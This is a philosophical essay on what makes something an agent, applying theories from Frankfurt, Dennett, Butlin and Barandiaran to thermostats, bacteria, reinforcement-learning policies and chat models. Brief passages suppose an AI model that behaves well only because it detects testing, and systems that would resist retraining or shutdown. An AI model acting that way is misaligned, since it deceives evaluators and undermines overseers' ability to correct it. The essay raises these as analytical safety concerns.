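In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) objects that critics can answer a more detailed plan with a more detailed counterexample. If the plan was to kill with a bullet to the chest, the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Even if the plan specifies the bullet's exact path, an invisible superhero might steer the bullet along it. Di Nucci argues that the killer lacks control over the death in each case, so causes alone cannot define action.

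A defender of the causal theory can reply that sensitivity to circumstances is already a kind of control. Either way, to settle whether the climber acted, an investigator has to know both what happened and what the climber would have done in different circumstances.

### Guidance and initiation

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that an agent's guidance of a movement while it happens makes it an action, whatever came before. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. If the driver is happy with its speed and direction, he may never touch the wheel or the brake. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is ready and able to intervene.

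Frankfurt extended the idea to animals. A spider walking across a table directs its own legs, as an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If somebody pulls one of the legs forward, the movement merely happens to the spider. Frankfurt saw the same contrast between raising your arm and having somebody lift it. An account of action therefore cannot depend on abilities that spiders lack, such as reflecting on one's reasons.

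Requiring guidance handles the climber case well, because he was not in control of his fingers, but it is less clear whose guidance counts. Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when it adjusts to compensate for interference, which includes pupils adjusting to light and a thermostat adjusting to a draught. He distinguishes guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent. This works for pupils because we already know that the agent is the person, not the pupil, but it doesn't help us decide whether there is an agent at all in the case of a thermostat.

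Other philosophers hold that agency is the power to start an action, perhaps for no reason and with no prior intention. Some of them think that the agent itself causes the action, and that this does not reduce to causation by its beliefs and desires. One objection is that the agent also exists when it is not performing the action, so its existence alone cannot explain why the action happened when it did. The view also does not explain how agents control what they do, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a computer program for such a power. Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* makes the related suggestion that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and questions whether systems like ChatGPT qualify.

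### Fuller and simpler kinds of agency

Some accounts describe what people have and simpler agents lack. In 1971 Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. David Velleman concluded that the standard theory leaves out the agent, because a person can disown any ordinary desire that moves them. He suggested that the role of the agent is played by a motive nobody can disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Mele replied that a smoker who gives in half-heartedly is still the agent who smokes, and that a desire cannot be an agent because it cannot deliberate or decide.

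Bratman explains fuller agency in terms of planning. People make plans that commit them to a course of action over months or years, and they adopt policies about which of their desires to count as reasons. These policies help make somebody the same agent over time. Bratman also holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do, and that the agent then reasons about means rather than ends. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, the learning from reward that Sutton and Barto describe, gives reason to doubt both claims.

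Neither account is a good minimum requirement for agency in safety work. The can-collecting robot has no second-order desires, but it still has a reason to keep its battery charged. Both accounts do, however, describe properties that would make a system harder to control. A system that wanted to keep its present desires would have a motive to resist retraining, and one that could follow a plan for months could do more harm than one that lost its plan within an hour.

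Other philosophers think the standard theory demands too much. Philosophers usually take beliefs, desires and intentions to be mental representations, which are internal states that stand for something in the world. A bacterium probably has none, yet Barandiaran and colleagues count it as a minimal agent. Even people seem to do without them when they drive a familiar route or improvise jazz. Defenders of the standard theory answer that these activities serve goals the person does represent, such as getting home. A few philosophers try to explain all agency without representations, but they have trouble explaining how someone saves for retirement, because nothing in that person's present surroundings could guide the behaviour on its own.

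Pacherie (2026) writes in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action generally makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler agents. One way to avoid this problem is to treat the standard theory as an account of one important kind of agency and leave room for others.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett approached the subject through prediction. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. This fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only physics will do. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent:

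1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its experience.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
3. Predict that it will do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Somebody playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by attributing beliefs and desires to it, without knowing anything about the program. For example, the player can expect the computer not to take a knight if it "knows" that doing so would lose a rook it "wants" to keep. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense.

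The method also works, up to a point, on clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a restriction that would exclude the thermostat. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we can explain all its behaviour without mentioning wants. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single mechanical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. What they have in common is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it.

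*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes early work in which Dennett held that we can decide on pragmatic grounds whether to use the intentional stance, without asking whether the object really has beliefs. Most supporters of the standard theory are realists, who think we do need to ask this. For them, a system has a belief only if it has the right kind of internal state with the right content, however well the stance predicts its behavior.

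Dennett replies that the intentional stance picks out something objective. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* presents his example of Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. If they never treated people as having beliefs and desires, they would miss real patterns. For example, ordering a pizza by phone and ordering one through an app involve very different movements, and a Martian who knew only the physics would not see what the two have in common.

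The realist objection still matters in practice. Two chat models might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack during testing, one because it avoids causing harm and the other because it has detected the test. A developer who treats both as harm-avoiding will predict their behaviour in the tests equally well, but will be wrong about the second once it is in use. Dennett could say that the models' later behaviour would distinguish them, but the developer needs to do so before release, and evidence about internal states could help. Researchers have since turned Dennett's intentional stance into mathematical measures, which face the same difficulty.

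### Applying the theories to AI

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for the simplest difference between AI systems that are agents and those that are not. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that agency requires learning. In Dretske's account, a bird learns to peck at red pellets because a state of its visual system correlates with their presence. When that state later causes pecking, the pecking is an action.

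Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, an agent. AlexNet learns to answer "panda" because certain patterns inside it go along with pictures of pandas, but it pursues no goal. Supervised learning gives it the correct answer for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and serve to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole run.

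Reinforcement learning meets this condition. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, *a′* is the best action there according to the current estimates, and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less.

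Suppose a game starts in a room with a coin and a door. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Going through the door earns nothing but leads to a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, each update adds half the error, and the program chooses actions at random at first.

The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10 and the estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1. The program now ranks the door above the coin because the door leads to the chest, even though going through the door earns nothing in itself.

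Butlin concludes that systems trained in this way are agents, and that they remain agents after their developers switch off the learning, because their outputs still result from it. A program trained by supervised learning to copy such a system's moves is not an agent, even if it plays identically. Neither is a language model trained only to predict the next word of existing text, since its outputs during that training never affect its later inputs. This last conclusion may not apply to current AI agents, because their developers also train them by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks.

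The verdict on the copy is awkward for safety purposes, because two programs that would do the same thing in every situation are equally dangerous, whatever their histories. Butlin, however, wants to explain where a system's goals come from. A system's history can still be useful evidence for safety, since a program that learned from consequences and one that learned by imitation may behave differently in situations that neither encountered in training.

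Researchers also disagree about whether a system must predict the results of its actions to be an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The program in the coin game lacks this ability because it stores only how good each action is, not what the action leads to. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) compare such programs to people's fast, intuitive thinking and argue that the programs can have a kind of intentionality without planning.

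Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency as a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (by which he means acting for reasons). Goal-directedness comes first because a system without it is not an agent. A system has the minimum degree of it if attributing goals to the system helps to predict or explain its behaviour, as in Dennett's account. Bacteria and chess programs meet this minimum, but pocket calculators do not.

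A more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires a system to work out which action has the best expected outcome instead of relying on habit. Psychologists test for this by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. If the rat presses less before it can learn that pressing now brings bad food, it is taking the outcome into account, but if it keeps pressing as often, it is acting from habit. Researchers could run similar tests on AI systems.

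Dung disagrees with a later article in which Butlin argued that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung thinks that representing such facts amounts only to the more demanding kind of goal-directedness. Acting for reasons usually requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. This requirement is close to Frankfurt's view of persons, and few if any animals would meet it.

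On Dung's profile, a plain chatbot lacks autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and it lacks efficacy because it only produces text that someone else must act on. He warns that it could still cause great harm by deceiving people.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language model agents, even with tools and memory, are not normal agents because they inherit hallucinations and unpredictability from the models inside them. Such agents have since completed much longer tasks, which is evidence that they can keep to a goal within a task, but weaker evidence that they have any goal that lasts from one task to the next.

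### Eight test cases

The following cases are useful for testing any definition of agency, because each raises a different problem.

1. **A rock that happens to block a pipe.** The rock may cause a flood, but it does not respond to anything. A definition that includes it fails to separate acting from having effects.
2. **A thermostat.** It corrects departures from a set temperature, but somebody else chose the temperature and built the mechanism. At stake is whether simple feedback is enough for agency, and whether a goal can come entirely from a designer or user.
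3. **A bacterium following sugar.** It needs the sugar to live, but it probably has no beliefs or intentions. The question is whether agency needs mental representations, and whether being alive makes a difference.
4. **A Parkinson's tremor.** The shaking comes from the person's own nervous system, yet it happens to them. A definition has to separate what an agent does from what merely goes on inside it, such as a robot arm shaking because of a faulty motor.
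5. **A frozen game-playing policy.** Reinforcement learning produced it, but it no longer learns. This case tests whether agency depends on a system's history or only on what it would do now.
6. **A chat model.** It answers a message and stops. The issue is whether it chooses its words for their effect on the user or only continues the text in a likely way.
7. **A chat model with tools and memory.** The trained model may be the same as in the previous case, but the whole system can act, see the results and take notes. If only this version is an agent, a definition has to say which part of it is the agent.
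8. **A company.** It can pursue a goal that none of its employees cares about. Philosophers disagree about whether groups really have beliefs and intentions, or whether only their members do. The answer also affects how to treat large teams of AI agents.

The table applies four of the accounts to these cases. Many of the verdicts are inferences, since the philosophers did not discuss every case. The four accounts give the same verdict only for the rock and the tremor.

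| Case | Standard theory, for a realist | Frankfurt's guidance | Dennett's stance | Butlin's learning condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Unclear | Yes, barely | No |
| Bacterium | No | Probably | Yes, in a simple way | Only if it learns |
| Tremor | No | No | No | No |
| Frozen policy | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Chat model | Disputed | Unclear | Yes | Not if it only learned to predict text |
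| Chat model with tools and memory | Disputed | Probably | Yes | If it learned from the results of its actions |
| Company | Disputed | Probably | Yes | Unclear |

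## Three conditions for the simplest agents, and whether they depend on the observer

Instead of starting from human intention, Barandiaran and colleagues start from the simplest agents. They observe that most definitions describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. From this they derive three conditions:

1. Individuality: the agent is distinct from its surroundings.
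2. Interactional asymmetry: the agent, and not the environment, modulates how the two interact.
3. Normativity: the agent's behaviour can succeed or fail by some goal or norm.

They add that the boundary and the norm must come from the system itself, not an observer. Other researchers think this is impossible because somebody always has to choose where the boundary lies and what counts as a goal.

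### Individuality and the regress argument

An observer can draw a line around any collection of things. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody works there. Physical forces hold a clock together, but what counts as part of the clock depends on people's interest in telling the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think researchers usually call robots agents on similar grounds, because the parts move as one unit and somebody finds the whole useful.

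They object to this with an argument that draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas:

1. Suppose that a system is an individual only because an observer treats it as one.
2. The observer must then already be an individual.
3. If the observer's individuality also comes from an observer, that second observer needs a third, and so on without end.
4. Some individuals must therefore set themselves apart from their surroundings without an observer's help.

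A living cell does this by continually rebuilding itself and the membrane around it.

The argument proves less than the condition requires. It shows that at least some individuals must distinguish themselves from their surroundings, but those individuals could be human beings. Humans could then grant individuality to a robot, and the chain would end after one step. To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need the further premise that individuality granted by others is not enough for agency. They support this premise mainly by observing that agents seem unified in themselves, whether or not anybody finds them useful.

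### Interactional asymmetry

An individual and its surroundings always affect each other, so acting has to involve more than this interaction. One suggestion is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. A bacterium uses its own energy to move when it swims, but not when it drifts in a current. But a bird gliding towards a target also seems to be acting, even though it gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with tiny movements of its wings.

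Another suggestion is to use statistics, and call a system the source of changes outside it if changes inside it regularly precede and predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues compare somebody who falls off a cliff with somebody who dives off it into the sea. Apart from a split second at the edge, gravity and the air dominate both descents, so statistical measures would probably miss the difference unless researchers had a large sample of nearly identical falls and dives.

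They therefore replace causation with the weaker idea of modulation, which they express in three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*) during an interval *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third adds the asymmetry because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*, for a limited time.

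Before the dive, the diver interacts with solid ground. A few muscle movements (changes in *S*) remove the ground from the interaction (a change in *p*), and the diver goes into free fall. The same movements further from the edge would only produce a hop, so an action's effect also depends on the rest of *Q*.

Putting on a coat is a simpler example. Suppose a person's skin is at 33 °C, the air is at 3 °C, and heat flows at *k* watts per degree of difference. If *k* is 10, the person loses 300 watts and the air gains 300. If the coat lowers *k* to 4, the flow drops to 120 watts. By putting on the coat, the person has changed *k*, which governs how heat flows between them and the air. A gust of wind could also change *k* by blowing the coat off, but an agent makes such changes systematically and repeatedly.

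It is hard to decide what belongs in *p*. Somebody could model the coat as another object in the environment, with its own position. Putting it on would then be an ordinary effect of *S* on *E*, and the asymmetry would disappear. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that some constraints cannot be redescribed this way, and give the diver's relation to the cliff edge as an example. But they concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as modulation and what as ordinary interaction.

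### Normativity

A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and is the source of the movement, yet the tremor is not an action. Barandiaran and colleagues say this is because the tremor does not respond to any norm of the person's own. A system can violate a norm, as when a bacterium fails to find food, but it cannot violate a law of nature such as gravity.

In the simplest agents, the norms come from what the system needs to keep itself going. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. Three chemicals produce one another in a cycle:

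A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Each turn of the cycle uses one A and one food molecule (F), and produces two A, one waste molecule (W) and one membrane molecule (M). The cycle has to make M fast enough to replace decaying parts of the membrane. The membrane has to let food in fast enough to keep the cycle running, but slowly enough that the cell does not burst. A protocell that departs too far from these rates falls apart, regardless of what an observer thinks of it.

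A sceptic can accept the chemistry and still deny that the protocell *ought* to do anything. A candle flame also keeps itself going and needs oxygen. Barandiaran discusses a similar case, a tornado, which maintains its own pattern but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. He concludes that an agent must actively control some of the conditions on which it depends. This requirement of control separates a bacterium from a tornado, but it does not explain why the need to survive creates an "ought" for the bacterium and only a causal dependence for the tornado.

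### Five cases and the full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No, the flow is purely physical | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
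| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, the kitten needs to stay warm | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food, guided by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The kitten and the tremor show that neither asymmetry nor normativity is enough for agency on its own. Both conditions also require an individual to apply to. These judgments are about particular interactions, so the same kitten could be an agent when it crawls towards its mother.

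Under the full definition, a system *S* is an agent for a particular coupling *C* with an environment *E* if and only if it meets two requirements.

1. *S* is an open autonomous system, which means that:
   - *S* is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
   - *E* consists of the processes outside *S* that can affect *S* and that *S* affects;
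   - *S* depends on certain conditions, which *S* specifies and which in turn depend on *E*.
2. *S* modulates *C* adaptively, which means that:
   - *S* alters the constraints that determine how *S* and *E* interact;
   - the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up *S*.

Every living system that has to regulate its interactions qualifies, but the processes do not have to be biological and could be social habits or patterns of activity in a brain. Researchers disagree about whether anything without a living body could qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed, so the can-collecting robot is not an agent by their definition, even though it reliably returns to recharge.

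The last clause is too strict if read literally. Some bacteria swim towards chemicals that bind to their receptors but that they cannot feed on. Swimming towards such a chemical does nothing to maintain the bacterium, so it would not count as an agent in that interaction. But the point of normativity was that agents can fail. The clause works better if it requires only that this kind of modulation usually helps the agent maintain itself.

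Barandiaran and colleagues also think the system as a whole must do the modulating, because a separate controller with a fixed norm would act on the rest of the system from outside. They leave open what this implies for reflexes, which can help an animal while operating independently of the rest of it.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, the reinforcement learning researchers Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one must choose a reference frame before determining whether a system has agency. They treat having a goal and adapting behaviour to it as separate conditions, so a frame consists of four choices: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a test for having a goal and a test for adapting.

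Their example for the boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person who grips a stick to feel their way in the dark seems to sense the ground at its tip, so the stick functions as part of the person. If the same person holds it loosely and examines it, the stick is an object in the environment.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that even the optimal policy can depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. In a simplified version of his example, a program sees through a colour camera, but the first step of its software turns every picture grey. The program chooses one of two doors, each with a red or green lamp behind it, and earns a point if it then presses the button that matches the colour of the lamp behind the chosen door. The lamp is red 90% of the time behind the left door and 50% of the time behind the right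 door.

If the grey conversion is part of the agent, the environment supplies colour pictures. The optimal policy is then to match the lamp, which earns one point behind either door, so the choice of door doesn't matter. If the conversion is part of the environment, the environment supplies grey pictures. The optimal policy is then to go left and press red, which earns 0.9 points on average, whereas going right earns 0.5. The program and the game are the same in both descriptions. A program that sees only grey could do worse by copying the first policy's door choices, because that policy may go right.

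Jiang also points out that moving the boundary does not change the expected return of any fixed policy or the behavior of many learning algorithms. It does change the ideal with which we compare the program and some of the theorems about it. In another of his examples, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under one description of a problem, but only −0.5 under an equivalent description. The second guarantee is useless because no reward in the example is below zero. A theorem about an agent's safety could likewise be informative under one boundary but not another.

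For the condition that a system be the source of its action, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They argue that whether a system is the source depends on which variables we include in a causal model. Their claim matters for methods that search such models for agents.

Goals are harder to pin down, since every system, even the stone in the Builder's game, behaves as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C behaves just as it would if that were its goal. Rewards do not solve the problem, because a reward function that is always zero makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. We need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal is useful, to exclude these empty goals.

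"Adapting" is similarly ambiguous. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes the rule that determines that output.

The following table shows how these choices could lead to opposite verdicts on a thermostat.

| Choice | A frame in which it is an agent | A frame in which it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor, dial and switch | Sensor and switch, with the dial outside |
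| Causal variables | Temperature, switch and heater | The owner's choice of setting as well |
| Test for having a goal | Attributing the goal helps to predict behaviour | The system sets the goal itself |
| Test for adapting | The output changes with the input | The rule changes with experience |

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They offer no formal proof, no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no settled way to choose between frames.

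The comparison with frames in physics also fits some choices better than others. A train passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. Everybody means the same thing by "moving", and a rule converts measurements in one frame into measurements in the other. The choice of boundary is at least somewhat like this. But people who use different tests for having a goal seem to mean different things by "goal", much like the people who argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. The verdict changes with the meaning of the word, but this does not show that the facts about the thermostat depend on the observer.

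### Does self-maintenance single out one frame?

Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the system's own processes determine its boundary. A process belongs to the system if it depends on other processes in the network and helps keep some of them going. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but does not depend on the plant, so it belongs to the environment. Leaves and roots depend on each other however anyone describes them.

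The test rules out many boundaries, but it can still leave several. A beaver's dam would decay without the beaver's upkeep, and the pond behind it protects the beaver, so the dam may count as part of the same network. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether an agent includes its tools or the parts of its environment that depend on it. They also allow self-maintaining systems to overlap. A smoker's body and smoking habit could both be such systems, and the next cigarette maintains the habit while damaging the body. An observer has to choose which system to assess before judging whether smoking that cigarette is a success.

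Self-maintenance is also only one possible criterion. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) ties agency to a system's capacity for modelling, and Butlin ties it to a kind of learning. Both criteria concern real properties of systems, but they pick out different systems than self-maintenance does.

Barandiaran argues that his criterion marks a real difference in nature and is more than a convenient description. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules of sound energy, yet it might lead millions of people to travel to another country. Physically pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. To explain the journey, we have to know how people are organised and what they are trying to do. He also challenges sceptics to explain why talk of agents is convenient for some systems and not for others.

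The challenge is fair, but the energy figures do not establish his criterion. A faint sound could also set off a large bomb with an acoustic trigger, even though a bomb does not maintain itself.

The two views are therefore largely compatible. Once we ask which processes maintain one another, the world determines much of the answer, but whether we should ask that question depends on our purpose. It is a good question for a biologist studying how the first agents arose, but less useful for predicting which AI systems will resist being switched off, since these need not be self-maintaining.

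### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find an agent's boundary statistically, using the Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of variables. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables whose values, once known, make the rest of the network irrelevant to predicting it.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Markov blankets with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Gloria, a neighbour, phones the owner if she hears it. The Markov blanket of the variable "movement" contains its causes (burglar and cat), its effect (alarm) and the other cause of that effect (surge). If the owner knows the values of all four, a call from Gloria provides no further evidence about movement.

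In general, if μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and *b* for the blanket, then

*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) *p*(η | *b*).

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses blankets as the boundaries of physical systems in his free energy principle, a theory of how self-organising systems maintain suitable exchanges with their environment. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), he divides the blanket into sensory states, which external states influence directly, and active states, which they do not. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) gives two intuitive examples, the membrane of a cell and the receptors and muscles that bound the nervous system. One animal contains both, so the statistics do not determine whether we should treat the cell or the nervous system as the agent.

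A more basic objection is that "movement" in the alarm network has a Markov blanket, but nobody thinks it is an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a blanket in Pearl's sense is a feature of a scientist's model, and that treating it as a boundary in the world requires additional philosophical assumptions. The conclusion then rests mostly on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two readings lie on a continuum, although they accept the warning against drawing conclusions about reality from a modelling tool.

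Blankets may be too common to identify agents. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) defends the free energy principle by arguing that essentially all physical systems have blankets, and it defines "things" partly in terms of them. If rocks have blankets too, something else must distinguish agents from rocks. Blankets may instead be too rare. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports difficulties with them in two standard models of systems out of equilibrium, a category that includes living things. *On Bayesian Mechanics* answers similar results by arguing that blankets are rare or hard to construct only in small systems with few dimensions.

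Methods that look for boundaries in data or models can give a definite answer, but only after somebody has chosen the variables and the measure. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) classifies objects by how their Markov blankets behave over time, and the resulting types are specific to an environment. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) instead measures how far the parts of a system form an integrated whole. In its model of two interacting parts, the main unit is sometimes the agent and sometimes the agent together with its environment.

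### Attempts to make the definition exact

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted a definition that researchers could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables to identify the system, its environment and its norms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports two reasons to doubt that this goal is close. In 2016 Simon McGregor objected that the three conditions are hard to state mathematically, and proposed using Dennett's intentional stance instead. In 2025 Baltieri and Suzuki examined the free energy principle, integrated information theory and dynamical systems theory, and found that none of them met all the requirements.

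Ohmura and colleagues want to explain what starts an action, which they think the intentional stance leaves out. The main division in their model is between two levels inside the system. The lower level consists of continuous physical quantities and includes both the agent's body and the environment. The upper level selects equations for the lower level to satisfy, and changes them according to its own law. Feedback then adjusts the physical quantities to reduce the error.

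For example, suppose *X* multiplies a number by 2, *Y* adds 3 to it, and the upper level requires that the order of the two operations make no difference. Starting from 1, adding first gives 8 and multiplying first gives 5, so the error is 3. The lower level can remove the error by changing the 2 to 1 or the 3 to 0. But if the upper level switches to requiring that applying *X* twice have the same result as applying it once, the error becomes 4 − 2 = 2, even though the lower level hasn't changed. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law that makes these switches with the "I" that starts an action.

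They claim the model meets all three conditions, but it assumes a boundary between system and environment without explaining how a system draws one. They also admit it is not yet clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals for itself. Any real system has to store its current equations in some physical form. If we count that memory as part of the lower level, a single set of laws could cover everything, and the upper level would no longer have an independent role. Whether the model contains an "I" would then depend on how we divide its variables, the kind of choice that Abel and colleagues describe.

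Other work has applied the three conditions to a simulated robot. The robot's controller strengthens patterns of sensing and moving that the robot repeats, and lets unused patterns fade. A pattern can therefore sustain itself by leading the robot to repeat it, as a habit does. Some of these patterns arguably qualify as individuals, and they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. If they also meet the other conditions, the agents are the habits and not the robot, and a single robot could contain several.

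## Whether an agent needs a body

The robot whose habits might be agents existed only in a computer simulation, so it is debatable whether it had a body. Under some definitions of agency, such as Beer's, whether a system is an agent depends on whether it has a body. But researchers mean several different things by "body", and a system can have one in some of these senses but not in others.

### Four senses of "embodied"

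Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six notions of embodiment, several of which overlap. Disputes about agency mostly involve four senses, which become more demanding as they go on:

1. The system and its environment can change each other's states. This is called structural coupling.
2. The system has a physical body.
3. The system has a body with sensors and motors, through which it perceives and acts.
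4. The system has a living body, which keeps producing its own parts and the boundary around them.

In 1999 Quick and colleagues defined embodiment in the first sense, which requires so little that their own example is a granite outcrop in Antarctica. The outcrop is embodied because the wind acts on it and it diverts the wind. Software agents also meet this definition, which is how Franklin could call them embodied. Requiring a physical body excludes software but still includes the outcrop, along with chairs and tables. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define embodiment without including trivial cases.

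Requiring sensors and motors excludes the outcrop, but Ziemke found it hard to say what distinguishes a sensor from other channels of influence. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and opens a switch. We can describe the strip as a temperature sensor or simply as metal that bends. The fourth sense, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, has a clearer boundary. They contrasted living things, such as a cell that makes more of itself, with machines that produce something other than themselves, such as a car factory.

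The table below applies the four senses to the eight test cases. Software counts as having no physical body, following Ziemke, although it always runs on a physical computer.

| Case | Coupled to an environment | Physical body | Sensing and moving body | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
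| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen game-playing policy | Yes, while it plays | No | No, unless it controls a robot | No |
| Chat model | Yes, while it runs | No | No | No |
| Chat model with tools and memory | Yes, while it runs | No | No, unless the tools include a robot | No |
| Company | Yes | Unclear | Only through its staff and machines | No |

The person with the tremor has a body in all four senses, but the tremor isn't an action. Having a body is therefore not enough for agency, though it might be necessary.

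Engineers sometimes use "embodied" in yet another way. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), which describes research at Meta, counts avatars, wearable devices and robots as embodied, but not agents that exist only on the web and have no visual form. Giving a chat model an animated face could therefore make it embodied, even if the face didn't let it sense or do anything new.

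### Three arguments for requiring a body

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central model of the world. Instead, they had layers of simple controllers, each linking sensors to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander. Such a robot needs no map to avoid a chair, because it can sense the chair when it gets there. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model". His case for bodies runs roughly as follows:

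1. Robots can cope with a changing world by linking sensing directly to action.
2. If a system does use internal symbols, something has to connect those symbols to the world.
3. Only physical sensors and motors can make this connection.
4. Therefore, an intelligent system needs a sensing and moving body.

The third premise is doubtful. A program that tidies a computer's files can delete a file, list the directory and find that the file's name has gone. This connects the names it uses to something outside the program, even though the program has no motors. Brooks could reply that he meant the physical world, and a program with no sensors would struggle to learn about chairs. But an agent that works only with files may not need to know about chairs. His conclusion is also about intelligence, which is not the same as agency.

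Other researchers doubt that a robot body is enough. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) describes John Searle's story of a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols he doesn't understand. When critics suggested putting the room inside a robot, Searle answered that the robot's camera would only send the man more symbols.

Enactivists hold that minds grow out of the activity of living things, so they look for the missing ingredient in life itself. Their argument depends on precariousness. A system is precarious if it must keep acting in the right ways to avoid falling apart.

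1. An agent must have goals of its own, so that its actions can succeed or fail by its own standard.
2. Only a precarious system has goals of its own.
3. Only living systems are precarious in the relevant way.
4. Therefore, only living systems are agents.

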